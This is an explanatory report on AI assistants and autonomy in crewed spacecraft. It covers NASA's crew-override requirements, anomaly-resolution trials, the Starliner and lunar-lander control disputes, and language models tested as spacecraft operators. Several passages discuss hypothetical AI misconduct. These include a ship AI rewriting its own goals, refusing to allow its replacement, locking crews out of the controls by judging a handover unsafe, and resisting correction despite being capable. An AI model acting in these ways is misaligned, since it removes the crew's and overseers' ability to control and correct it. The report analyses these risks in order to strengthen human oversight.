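Researchers at Texas A&M University have run controlled trials of a simpler assistant, Daphne-AT. The university's Bioastronautics and Human Performance Lab describes it as software that detects and diagnoses anomalies and recommends a course of action. It uses a knowledge base that links known anomalies to the components involved and the procedures for fixing them.

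In the laboratory trial described by Josan et al. (2022) in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, each participant dealt with five anomalies with the assistant and five without it, in a virtual model of a NASA habitat. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025) report in *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* that 12 people took part. With Daphne-AT, participants resolved more anomalies in less time and with less mental effort, according to Texas A&M Engineering, but their awareness of the situation did not change significantly. That last result is a little worrying for oversight, because people who fix a fault faster without understanding it any better are no better prepared to take over when the assistant is wrong.

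The team then moved to HERA, a habitat in Houston where NASA isolates volunteer crews for weeks at a time. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva et al., 2022) describes the first mission there, in late 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder ones, again using the assistant for half. Eight crews eventually spent 45 days each in HERA. San Saba News reports that this time the assistant made no significant difference to how long participants took.

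The HERA result is probably the better guide to a real mission, because the participants were engineers, pilots and other professionals living as a crew. But the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Neither trial is much of a guide to the incidents behind the Mars calculation, because the laboratory participants and the HERA crews followed the same set procedures, whereas the station's urgent incidents often had none.

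Assistants based on language models could in principle handle a wider range of questions, but less is known about how well they work with crews. In work for the German Aerospace Center, Knestel (2025) tested a small, locally run model that answered questions about an experiment with remote-controlled robots. One ISS astronaut used it in a preliminary trial. The system was workable, but some of its answers were made up. A more useful trial for a Mars ship would include a signal delay and faults with no written procedure. It would also compare a crew alone, a crew with an AI, and the AI alone. Without the AI-alone case, the trial could not show whether the crew improved the AI's decisions.

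### Ships between the stars

At the station's average rate, a century-long voyage would have 170 urgent incidents. An AI with a 99% chance of solving each one would have only an 18% chance of solving them all. To have a 95% chance, it could fail on no more than about one incident in 3,300. Steve Chien, who worked on Perseverance's planner, told Inverse that even a 60-year cruise would be unprecedented for a craft operating by itself, and that the craft would need to be "self-healing". Voyager 1 has worked for 49 years, but engineers on Earth have repeatedly helped it. In 2024, for example, they moved some of its software away from a failed memory chip.

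Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, distinguish four kinds of interstellar probe by the work their AI would do:

| Probe | Its job | What its AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science plan made on Earth | Image and signal recognition, some choice of priorities |
| Philosopher | Plan its own research | The ability to form and test hypotheses |
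| Founder | Build a home for people, perhaps raising the first settlers from embryos | Mining, design, construction and testing, plus social skills to raise children |
| Ambassador | Speak for humanity to aliens | A Philosopher's abilities, plus translation and conversation |

To compare these AIs, they use a measure called pragmatic general intelligence:

$$\Pi = \sum_{\mu,g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V_{\mu,g}$$

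Here $V_{\mu,g}$ is how well the AI can be expected to achieve goal $g$ in environment $\mu$, and $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are the weights given to each environment and goal. An Explorer trained only on the solar system scores well in similar places, but Hein and Baxter claim that its score approaches zero as its surroundings become less familiar. The formula expresses this assumption about the AI's performance but does not prove it. It does show that an excellent record near Earth may be weak evidence of how the AI will perform elsewhere.

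Their Philosopher could avoid this limit by rewriting itself whenever it could prove that the new version would do better. Hein and Baxter note that it might also rewrite its goals, and that it is an open question how to prevent harm if it did. On a crewed ship, such a change could replace the goals people set before launch.

"Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel" (2018) concludes that most interstellar missions do not need AI as broadly capable as a person, because excellent specialised programs could do each task. The most likely exception is the Founder, a probe that would build habitats for settlers. Habitats are complicated enough to develop unexpected problems, and fixing those takes improvisation. A crewed starship is already a habitat when it leaves, so it would need something like a Founder's AI for the whole voyage.

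Their estimate of the AI's mass now looks too high. They assumed that human-level AI would need as much computing as a simulated brain, $10^{20}$ operations a second. For the 2050s they estimated 40 tonnes for the computer, 100 for solar cells, 100 for radiators and 20 for everything else. The National Academies appendix describes compact hardware that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of what they assumed. It also describes language models that run on local processors and match or approach people on many tests. The probe's AI would also be switched off between the stars for lack of sunlight, whereas a crewed ship's AI would have to stay on, and the ship would need another source of power anyway.

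Earth could still correct such an AI, but slowly. Hein and Baxter suggest transmitting an improved AI to a probe at the speed of light, so a ship near Proxima Centauri could receive a replacement about four years after Earth sent it. That would be too late for a leak but could help with a flaw that had persisted for decades. But the AI already aboard would have to allow the installation, or the crew would need a way to install the replacement themselves.

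Hein and Baxter also consider whether a probe could check that an alien AI was safe. They argue from Löb's theorem that a weaker program cannot, in general, prove a stronger one safe. A crew's simple checking program would have similar difficulty proving the whole ship AI safe. But if the AI supplied a proof that one planned burn was within limits, the program could check it, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

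Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is more pessimistic about existing AI. According to Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, Ellery argues that current methods can mostly handle the cruise, but exploring another star system would take near-human ability, and a long voyage would also require the ship to repair itself. Neural networks, which learn from examples, need more data than such a mission could provide, and people cannot easily see how they reach their answers. Programs built from explicit rules are easier to follow but fail when conditions do not match the rules, so Ellery favours combining the two. In *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, Ellery adds that training on the solar system would not transfer well to other systems, and doubts that anything beyond a quick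 flyby will succeed until researchers solve these problems.

Image-recognition networks improved enormously after 2012, although *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions* (Ellery, 2023) claimed that they had not improved significantly in 25 years. Language models often pick up a new task from one or two examples in their instructions, whereas Ellery says that neural networks cannot learn from single examples. Since the paper appeared, AI has settled long-open problems in mathematics, which weakens Ellery's doubt that it could form and test hypotheses, but a theory about an unfamiliar moon is still much harder to check than a proof.

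Ellery's point about repair has held up better. Ellery argues in the 2023 slides that a starship cannot carry a spare for every part, so it needs a workshop that can make any component, including the workshop's own, from about ten basic materials. A strong AI might know how to make a new valve but lack a working machine to make it. Greater intelligence would help it design around missing parts, but somebody would have to build and test the workshop before launch.

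Universe Today also asks how an AI would behave after decades in isolation, and says nobody can test this in advance. Engineers could simulate some of the voyage at high speed, but not every way the hardware might age or the AI might change as it learned. A crew could at least carry an unused copy of the AI from launch, start it every few years and give both versions the same test faults. If their answers differed, the crew would know that the working AI had changed, but not whether it had become worse. The test would also miss any error that both versions had carried since launch.

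## Rules on what a crew may override, 2021–2026

A crew that found a change in its ship's AI would need a way to take control from it. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the controls a crew must have on NASA's missions beyond low Earth orbit. NASA first issued the document, known as HEOMD-003, in March 2021, and Revision B, from May 2024, appears to be the latest version. It covers landers, habitats and transport ships, while Orion falls under older rules. NASA has yet to evaluate whether the technical requirements in HEOMD-003 are adequate for Mars.

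### The controls a crew must have

Clause 5.2.10 requires a ship to be able to perform, without any contact with Earth, every function whose loss could kill or permanently disable someone aboard. Designers have some leeway over slow hazards when a return vehicle is present, because the crew could leave. Either people or software can satisfy the clause, which does not specify how to divide the work between them.

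Clause 5.3.1 requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the ship wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. Bayt doesn't expect them to control every part directly. An astronaut probably couldn't work each valve that feeds propellant to an engine, but could use a throttle that moves many valves at once. Clause 5.3.3 requires remote control, normally from Earth, under the same three conditions. Because of signal delay, that clause requires less in practice as the ship gets farther away.

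Bayt justifies the crew's controls partly by arguing that crews improve a ship's performance in many situations. Strong AI would undermine that argument, because if the AI flew better than the crew whenever it was working properly, manual controls would prevent a catastrophe only when the AI failed. Designers would then have to justify the weight and cost of each control by citing failures that might never have happened before.

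Clause 5.4.1 is stricter because it requires manual control of the ship's path and attitude whether or not that would help. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command any path that the flight control system can produce. Bayt thinks the best solution is an independent flight control system that also bypasses failures in the main one. Offering the crew a choice of paths worked out by the guidance software does not count as manual control. So even if every burn on a ship AI's list was excellent, a captain who could only pick from that list would lack manual control.

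Apollo's approach program, P64, would probably not have met this standard by itself, because the commander could only move the target and let the computer steer to it. P66 comes much closer, since the commander tilted the craft directly. The crew must also have the displays, video, instruments or windows they need to fly safely, which Mir's commander lacked in 1997.

The minimum is much simpler for an uncrewed craft approaching a crewed one. The crew must be able to tell the approaching craft to stop, continue or back away. A crew that could not fly a complicated ship might still use commands like these sensibly, if stopping was safe.

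All these powers belong to the "crew", which HEOMD-003 defines as people aboard who are trained to monitor, operate and control at least part of the ship. A passenger is someone aboard who has no task in running it. An AI cannot be crew under this definition. But if an AI took over every task, an operator could stop training people to fly and class everyone aboard as a passenger. It is unclear who would then have the right to manual control.

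### The exception for dangerous handovers

Clause 5.3.2 requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, such as software that starts an abort or changes the ship's mode. The requirement applies only when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". This exception is sensible for a ship halfway through a landing, where a few seconds without control could be fatal, but its scope depends on how the ship is built.

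Suppose a voyage lasts 1,000 days, including ten hours of engine burns, and the crew needs 20 minutes to take over safely, about as long as Bainbridge's plant operators took to prepare for a shift. The table shows how much of the voyage the override requirement would cover as the ship AI ran more of the ship directly, with no backup system to fill in when it stopped.

| What the AI runs directly | Time to harm if it stops while cruising | Share of voyage when override is required |
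|---|---|---|
| Engine burns | Days | 99.96% |
| Burns and power | 2 hours | 99.96% |
| Burns, power and cooling | 10 minutes | 0% |

Giving the AI control of the cooling system reduces the share from nearly all of the voyage to none, although the AI is no less trustworthy. The second ship's share would also fall to zero if the crew lost so much skill that a handover took three hours.

The exception also depends only on the danger of the handover. If taking over had a 5% chance of killing the crew and leaving a faulty AI in charge had a 50% chance, the crew should take over. Yet HEOMD-003 counts any event that could kill someone as catastrophic, so a designer could argue that clause 5.3.2 requires no override in this case. Clause 5.3.1 ought to require one, because crew control would on balance prevent a catastrophe.

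Programme managers and NASA's technical authorities (the officials responsible for engineering, safety and health standards) decide before flight how to apply the exception. They could have software lock the controls whenever it calculates that a handover is unsafe. If a ship's AI did that calculation, it would have much the same power over the controls as HAL had.

Designers can avoid much of this problem by leaving cooling and air to simple controllers that keep working when the AI stops. The AI would adjust the controllers' settings, and a crew could disconnect the AI without causing an immediate emergency. NASA could require this by setting a maximum handover time and listing the phases of flight in which a longer handover is acceptable.

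NASA already limits one exception to a single phase of flight in a more general human-rating standard, published in December 2023 (NASA, 2023). The standard's override rule, as given in NASA's software handbook, has the same open-ended exception as HEOMD-003. But its rule on manual flight, also in the handbook, makes an exception only for the climb through the atmosphere, when the forces and heat on the rocket leave too little margin for manual control to help. Giving the ship's AI more tasks would not widen that exception.

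Under NASA's handbook, developers should also compare the time a crew procedure takes with the time to effect, and show that the override works. For a long voyage, a fair test would use a crew that had not practised for months, because a rested crew fresh from training would make the procedure seem quicker than it would be in flight.

People who might fly with such systems want more than clause 5.3.2 gives them. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, surveyed 25 people, most of whom had been astronauts or had lived in simulated missions. They considered it essential that an override always be available, and none favoured fully autonomous decisions. They accepted more risk from AI in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation. The survey went to 123 people, so those with strong opinions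 may be over-represented among the 25 who answered. It also measured what people want rather than whether an override would make them safer, and having one available during a landing burn may be dangerous.

### One error in every computer

Clause 5.2.6 requires the ship to have a way to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously. Careful testing does not satisfy the clause because, as Bayt notes, it is very hard to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously. The remedy depends on the phase of flight and how soon the fault would cause harm. A crew might have hours to reload a program during a cruise but no time during a landing.

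Spacecraft often run the same program on several computers and have them vote, so that the working computers can outvote one with broken hardware. But if the program itself contains an error, every computer may fail at the same moment, for example by dividing by zero or running out of time on the same calculation. Bayt calls this the "most insidious failure mode", because voting cannot help. Sometimes the only cure is to restart the computers, which may take longer than the crew has.

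Suppose three computers vote, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hardware failure during a landing. The vote goes wrong only if two of them fail, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. If the program they share has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, that is 100 in a million. The shared program is then over 30 times as likely as the hardware to cause a loss, and adding a fourth or fifth identical computer would not reduce the software risk. A backup running different software that works 99 times out of 100 would cut the total risk to about 1 in a million.

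This calculation optimistically assumes that the backup fails independently of the main program. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. A backup with different software still helps. The Space Shuttle had four computers running the same program and a fifth running a backup written by another company, though no crew ever had to use the backup in flight.

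HEOMD-003 allows three ways of dealing with a shared software error:

- **Provide another system** that can do the whole job, perhaps with different software. Bayt prefers this whenever it is possible.
- **Repair or restart the software**, if there is enough time before anyone comes to harm.
- **Accept the risk**, and explain why. Bayt expects this in "blackout zones", periods when a failure would do harm too quickly for anyone to respond.

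A strong ship AI makes the first of these requirements hard to meet. Copies of the AI could share its mistakes, and simple backup software could not match what it does. The backup might only hold the ship steady and keep the air breathable, so the crew would be safe for a while but have no one to repair the original fault. NASA does not count equipment that exists purely for emergencies towards this requirement, so Bowman's emergency boards in the draft of *2001* would not have met it.

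### Dragon, Starliner and Orion

SpaceX's Crew Dragon normally docks with the station by itself. On its first crewed flight, in May 2020, Doug Hurley tried its touchscreen controls before letting the capsule finish the docking. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that Crew Dragon received a waiver from NASA's manual control requirement despite these controls, and that SpaceX had years of experience with the cargo version before carrying people. That experience applied to much of the flight but hardly to docking, because the station's robotic arm had caught the early cargo ships. Only one Dragon had docked by itself before Hurley's flight, on an uncrewed test in 2019.

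Dragon has since built a better record. *NASA's Management of Its Commercial Crew Program*, a report by NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, counts 12 crewed missions to and from the station since NASA certified the capsule in 2020. Twelve successes alone would be weak evidence of safety, because a capsule that failed on one flight in five would still have about a 7% chance of completing 12 in a row. The case for Dragon's safety also depends on its tests, uncrewed flights and ability to back away from the station if something looks wrong.

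Starliner's thruster failures in June 2024 were a harder test of manual control. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), the commander, Butch Wilmore, praised the capsule's precision and said he had been tempted to give it his first ever 1, the best rating on the scale that test pilots use. Under HEOMD-003, a ship without failures should be rated from 1 to 3. Wilmore was also impressed by how the capsule handled with five thrusters offline. But The Space Review reports that NASA's later investigation found that for a time the capsule had been unable to move forward, towards the station, and had reduced control of its pitch and yaw.

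According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, the immediate cause was an automatic fault-detection system that had turned off all five thrusters, and the manual flying had not specifically contributed. Wilmore controlled the steering, but that did not restore the disabled thrusters. A crew overriding a ship AI could have the same problem if other programs decided which equipment was fit to use. The fault software was not necessarily wrong, since firing a bad thruster can make matters worse.

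NASA also waived a rule, set in advance, that would have ended Starliner's docking attempt after the loss of two thrusters, according to Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station*. After two more failures, returning to Earth looked even more dangerous than continuing, according to Astrospace's *Il viaggio della Starliner verso la ISS è stato tutt'altro che sicuro* (2025). Mission control asked Wilmore to let go of the controls so that it could reset the thrusters. He said he could do so only because he completely trusted the people there. Even after the reset, he was very reluctant to let the automatic system do the docking.

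A ship near Mars could not wait for such a reset from Earth. It would need its own way to test and restart its thrusters, and someone aboard with authority to decide whether to try.

Automation also let NASA bring Starliner back without its crew. According to NASA, the capsule landed in New Mexico after 93 days in space, while its astronauts waited to return on a Dragon. A rule requiring a pilot for every landing would have forced managers either to abandon the capsule or to risk the astronauts.

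In February 2026 NASA said it had classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, though it had not declared a mishap at the time. SpaceQ reports that NASA's safety advisers thought the lack of a declaration had left staff at NASA and Boeing unsure who could make decisions and who was responsible for the risk. Boeing as the builder, NASA as the customer and the commander aboard each had some claim to authority over the capsule. If they disagreed about a ship AI, even a perfect override would not settle who should use it.

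The crew of Artemis II flew Orion by hand in April 2026 because NASA wanted to know how it handled. On the first day they used their rocket's spent upper stage as a target and practised the close flying that later crews will need for docking. This gave Victor Glover and his crewmates the recent practice that Bainbridge thought operators need. But nothing had failed, so the exercise is better evidence of how Orion handles than of whether a crew could rescue it.

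### A lander that may have to land itself

The dispute with the most at stake is over the version of SpaceX's Starship meant to land astronauts on the Moon. NASA requires a manual control option in every phase of flight. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* confirms that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the design meets this requirement during descent. In March 2026 the auditors warned that the disagreement was getting worse. If it lasted until the critical design review, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might ask for another waiver. Blue Origin, which is building a second lander, had not yet made its main decisions about manual control.

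Developments Today's *A Critical Design Dispute* says SpaceX argues that full automation is safer because a person could not react quickly enough to balance so large a vehicle. The lander is 52 metres tall, compared with 7 for Apollo's, and the auditors worry that it could tip over on rough ground. The argument about reaction time is convincing for balance, but choosing a landing spot, as Armstrong had to, takes seconds rather than fractions of a second.

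The two jobs can be separated, as they were in P66. The pilot could command a direction and a rate of descent while the software kept the vehicle upright. This would probably meet the minimum in clause 5.4.1 if the pilot could send the lander to places the guidance had not suggested. It would not help if the balancing software failed, but a pilot probably could not save the vehicle in that case anyway.

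Software is also much better at finding a safe landing spot than it was in 1969. Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021 by comparing camera images with an onboard map and steering away from hazards. So a crew might add little on most landings. But Starship has never landed on the Moon, and one successful uncrewed test would be only limited evidence that it can do so reliably. The audit, which Futurism quotes, describes manual control as part of an "essential crew survival strategy". It seems reasonable for NASA to keep requiring manual control until there have been many more landings, even if crews hardly ever use it.

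SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA agreed to review the Dragon waiver for lessons about the lander. The review ought to consider that a capsule in trouble near the station can usually stop and back away, while a lander close to the surface has to land or climb within seconds.

### Who is legally in command

NASA's requirements apply to its own missions and those it pays for. A wider standard may follow. ISO's *Space systems* (2026) lists a set of safety rules for human-rated spacecraft that was still a committee draft in January. A private ship with no NASA astronauts aboard would mostly have to follow national law, which is based on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

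Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The state must authorise and continuously supervise the companies' activities. A government therefore could not escape responsibility by saying that an AI had made the decision. But the treaty does not define supervision or require a person to command the ship. Near Earth, officials might check a ship's data and order changes. For a starship, nearly all useful supervision would have to happen before launch, through licence conditions.

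Deciding who pays for damage could be harder. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state pays for damage its spacecraft does to another spacecraft only if the state, or a person for whom it is responsible, was at fault. An AI is not legally a person, so if it caused a collision even though its designers and operators had taken every reasonable precaution, the victim might have no one to blame. The better the AI's record, the harder it would be to show that trusting it had been careless.

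The space station commander has authority over equipment as well as crew, so that authority would cover an AI system aboard. The commander may use any reasonable and necessary means to carry out their duties, but answers to the flight director. Near Mars, the commander would need something closer to the "absolute authority" over safety that NASA's other commanders have. A ship AI would also need a rule for whose order to follow if an old instruction from Earth contradicted a new one from the commander.

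Shipping regulators have gone further in deciding who commands an autonomous vessel. Working groups drafting a code for autonomous ships at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, agreed that each ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master need not be aboard but must be able to intervene when necessary. One master may be responsible for several ships under certain conditions, and a ship may have several masters during a voyage but only one at a time. The IMO planned to start with a voluntary code in 2026 and have a binding one in force in 2032.

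Having only one master at a time would prevent the conflict between rival commanders in *Ancillary Justice*. The IMO's approach also keeps legal command with a person even if software does all the steering. But a master ashore can reach a ship at sea by satellite almost immediately, and a cargo ship that loses its computer can often drift until help arrives. Neither is true of a ship on the way to Mars. A master who had to be able to intervene in an emergency there would have to be aboard.

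A human master could also be blamed for a system over which she had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The master might be legally responsible for a ship AI that she could not understand and, because of the exception in clause 5.3.2, could not safely switch off. If the law holds her responsible for the ship, it should also let her refuse to leave port until she has seen the override work.

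## Language models as spacecraft operators, 2023–2026

Landing software like SpaceX's does one job that engineers have specified in detail. A language model, trained on huge amounts of text, can attempt almost any task described to it, so it is the closest thing so far to a strong ship AI. Since 2023, researchers have tried such models on simulated spacecraft, on a computer outside the space station and on a rover's route across Mars.

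A language model cannot read a sensor or fire a thruster by itself. Researchers usually connect it to a craft in a loop:

1. Ordinary software writes out the telemetry (the craft's sensor readings) as text, such as positions, speeds and remaining fuel.
2. The model reads this along with its standing instructions and chooses an action.
3. It enters the action in a fixed form, called a tool call, for example a thrust direction and a burn time.
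4. Conventional software carries out the call and sends back new readings.

The tools people give a model limit what it can control. A model whose only tool fires thrusters could steer the ship into a collision, but it could not let out the cabin air as HAL did. People can also take a tool away without understanding how the model reached its decisions.

### Flying in a video game

Kerbal Space Program is a video game about building and flying rockets, with fairly realistic orbital mechanics. In 2023 Ross Allen and colleagues described a set of contests built on it, in which software manoeuvres one craft around others that do not cooperate. In *Large language models as autonomous spacecraft operators in Kerbal Space Program* (2025), Alejandro Carrasco, Victor Rodriguez-Fernandez and Richard Linares reported using a language model as the pilot. BGR reported that the model's first instruction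 was "You operate as an autonomous agent controlling a pursuit spacecraft," and that ChatGPT came second.

That was a good result for a model not designed to fly. But the ranking doesn't measure how often the model would fail, and the contest tested manoeuvring rather than responses to anomalies.

A model with fixed instructions can also make the same mistake on every flight. To fix this, *GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a "playbook" of plain-language rules that changes between flights. In the test game, the model flies a craft called the Bandit and tries to get close to a second craft, the Lady, while staying away from a third, the Guard, without knowing in advance how the Guard will behave.

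For each decision, the model first reasons about what to do, within a fixed length limit, and then turns its intention into a thrust command. After a batch of flights, a larger, slower model studies extracts from them, mostly from the bad ones, and proposes corrections. These become new rules in the flying model's playbook, while the model itself stays unchanged. Each rule can have a condition that switches it on. For example, when the Guard closes in, one rule has the Bandit stop chasing the Lady and thrust sideways.

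The best playbook improved the average result in all four versions of the game, and the improvement was clear in three. In the version where the Guard blocks the way, the Bandit's closest approach to the Lady fell from an average of 292 metres to 89, while its closest approach to the Guard rose from 8 metres to 31. But the next two playbooks were worse on both measures, so the system does not improve steadily. In the version with a faster Guard, a simple steering rule without AI scored better than the best playbook.

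Updating the playbook is easier to oversee than retraining the model, because people can read the rules. A mission could have someone approve each new rule and keep the old playbooks in case a change made things worse. GUIDE has no approval step. The larger model works only between flights, so it could stay on Earth, where signal delay would do little harm.

### Slow advice on the space station

A language model has also operated in orbit, though only in a very small role. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes an experiment on a computer mounted outside the space station's Columbus module. Mousist believes this was the first flight of a language-model agent in a supervisory role. The aim was to have the computer do as much work as possible without overheating. A separate program, trained by trial and error, managed this from moment to moment by slowing down processor cores or switching them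 off. The language model read summaries of that program's performance and adjusted one setting, which controlled how much the program experimented.

The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and had to share one of the computer's 16 cores with the rest of the control software. Its replies took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes. In a laboratory on Earth this hardly mattered, because the temperature changed slowly. The station, however, goes around Earth every 90 minutes and spends about half of that time in sunlight. When the model reviewed the data every 15 minutes, its advice often arrived after conditions had changed. Mousist then matched the reviews to the orbit, so that the model could use one orbit to prepare for the next. The table gives the average number of times the computer exceeded its temperature limit:

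| Trial | Controller alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 24 hours | 89 | 51 |
| Station, advice every 15 minutes | 66 | 82 |
| Station, advice every 90 minutes | 66 | 22 |

The 90-minute cycle also raised average processor use from 40% to 48%, so the model did not keep the computer cool simply by letting it idle. Both station trials used the same baseline, and results varied a lot between runs. The increase from 66 to 82 could easily be chance, but the drop to 22 is harder to explain by chance.

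An AI aboard a ship can respond too late, because its processing time uses up the time to effect just as signal delay does for mission control. A reply that takes eight minutes is as late as an instant answer from controllers four light-minutes away, or about 72 million kilometres. Better hardware would shorten the wait. ASTREA limited the harm from slow replies by keeping the temperature controller running whether or not the model had answered.

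### A route across Mars

In December 2025 one of Anthropic's Claude models planned drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover followed these plans for 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The model, which can interpret images as well as text, worked on Earth from orbital photographs and slope data. It identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other hazards, then plotted a continuous path with waypoints, which are fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this work and rarely put waypoints more than 100 metres apart.

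The planners did not contribute to the route, but before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. According to NASA JPL, the purpose was to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. That purpose is narrower than checking whether the route was wise, although any trouble the virtual rover ran into would have been a warning. On Mars, the rover's own software still compared possible paths as it drove.

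Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude also wrote the commands. Neither account compares the routes with ones human planners would have chosen, so the drives show that a model can do the job but not that it does it better. The clearest likely gain is saving people time. The planning was at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since nothing went to Mars until people had checked and sent it, and a parked rover can wait a day for those checks.

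### Keeping the model away from the controls

Other researchers build systems that check the language model's output before it reaches the thrusters. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for spacecraft that approach and inspect one another. An operator might tell the craft to approach a target slowly, circle it for two orbits and then back off to 50 metres. The language model enters only those instructions in a structured form and leaves the other fields blank. Planning software fills in the blanks from a map of allowed manoeuvres, and an optimiser then works out the path. The system accepts the plan only if it obeys the laws of motion and the safety limits.

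Leading language models filled in the form exactly right for 98% of the test commands. A compact model with 9 billion parameters did so for 75%, or 88% when a checking program sent its answers back for revision. Model size matters because a spacecraft may have room only for a small computer.

The safety check cannot catch every remaining error. A plan can be safe and still circle the target once when the operator asked for two orbits. She could catch this mistake by reading the completed form before the burn, which is much easier than following the model's reasoning or the optimiser's calculations. Reading the form protects her power to set the craft's aims as well as to refuse an action.

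*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGES, an earlier system that drafts the path directly from the command. A solver then moves the draft to a nearby path that meets the safety limits. More than 90% of the resulting paths followed the command. SAGES also has a monitor that rejects commands unlike those in its training data. This is sensible for routine work, but in an emergency a captain may need to give a command that nobody has given before. She would then need the kind of manual control that NASA's clause 5.4.1 requires.

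In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) use a language model on the ground to run experiments. It reads the results of earlier experiments, changes the settings used to train a small control program, runs the training again and decides what to try next. Only the finished control program would fly. Because a lucky run can look like progress, a separate audit retrains the best version from fresh random starting points and removes the model's changes one at a time to see which ones helped.

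The approach was tested on two simulated problems, a rendezvous and a docking past a forbidden zone. In the docking problem, a random search over the same settings found no usable program, while the model's program stayed out of the zone in every run of the audit. Engineers can test and freeze such a program before launch, as they did with Apollo's software. But the finished program can't diagnose a fault outside the job it learned, so a Mars crew would still need something else for incidents that have no procedure, like those on space stations.

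### A copilot for power systems

In January 2026 researchers in China released SpaceHMchat, an assistant for the people who look after satellite power systems. Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management ...*, divide the work into four stages and use the language model differently in each:

- **What is the system doing?** The model follows a decision tree written by experts, for example to tell whether the battery is charging in sunlight.
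- **Is anything wrong?** It runs conventional detection programs on request.
- **What has failed?** A version trained on past faults names the likely one.
- **What should people do?** It searches manuals and old reports, then suggests repairs with references.

The tests used data from a laboratory copy of a satellite power system, in which the team could cause 17 types of fault. The model got the first stage right in all 50 trials. It identified faults correctly in 89% of more than 85,000 samples. In the last stage, it found and summarised relevant documents in about two minutes. Of its 965 references, 939 led to a document that people could open.

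The 89% is the most informative figure for a ship AI, because crews depend most on the ground for diagnosis. It is close to the 90% chance of solving each incident that would leave a three-year Mars mission with a 40% chance of an unsolved fault. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one real fault produces many samples and gives an operator several chances to diagnose it. On the other hand, SpaceHMchat only had to recognise known types of fault, and a fault still has to be repaired after it is identified.

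Di and colleagues call the system a copilot and leave the final decision to people. They argue that space work demands high reliability, that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine, and that humans must have absolute control. They would move to full autonomy only once language models exceed human ability and someone has settled who is responsible for what the models do. An agent could then send repair commands directly to the spacecraft.

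A third condition, which matters more on a crewed ship, should be that people can stop or replace the agent even when it disagrees. A model could meet the first two conditions, being better than any engineer and having a maker fully liable for damage, and still resist correction. The plan for the copilot also has a weakness that Bainbridge would have recognised. Junior staff would handle routine faults by asking the model, and senior experts would deal only with the hard ones. If the juniors never learn to diagnose the easy faults, it's unclear who will replace the experts when they retire.

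### Is AI ready to fly alone?

Space.com and Science News appeared to disagree in 2026 about AI operating spacecraft. In Space.com's *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*, the space investor Halliwell argued that AI supervision of satellites is becoming unavoidable because even a medium-sized fleet can get dozens of close-approach warnings a day, more than people can assess one by one. In Science News, Tremper (2026) concluded in July, in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, that AI was not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep travellers safe. In September, Tremper (2026), in *AI ... in space!*, called it too finicky and error-prone to run a whole ship. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, written for Science News's business readers, concluded that human experts should keep the final decision because AI struggles with unprecedented events.

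The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the version of Halliwell's article that Space.com heavily revised on 7 August is about satellites without crews, and Halliwell accepts that operators set the rules, review anomalies and can step in. A fleet owner can accept losing a satellite now and then, so a good record with satellites would not show that the same software was fit to run a ship with people aboard.

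The claim that AI lacks intelligence is now the weaker part of the Science News case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that this horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours and was doubling every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and diagnosing a stuck valve is different from diagnosing a software bug. But much of the diagnosis in the station's 2013 cooling failure was reasoning about data, and a model that can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day should be able to help with that.

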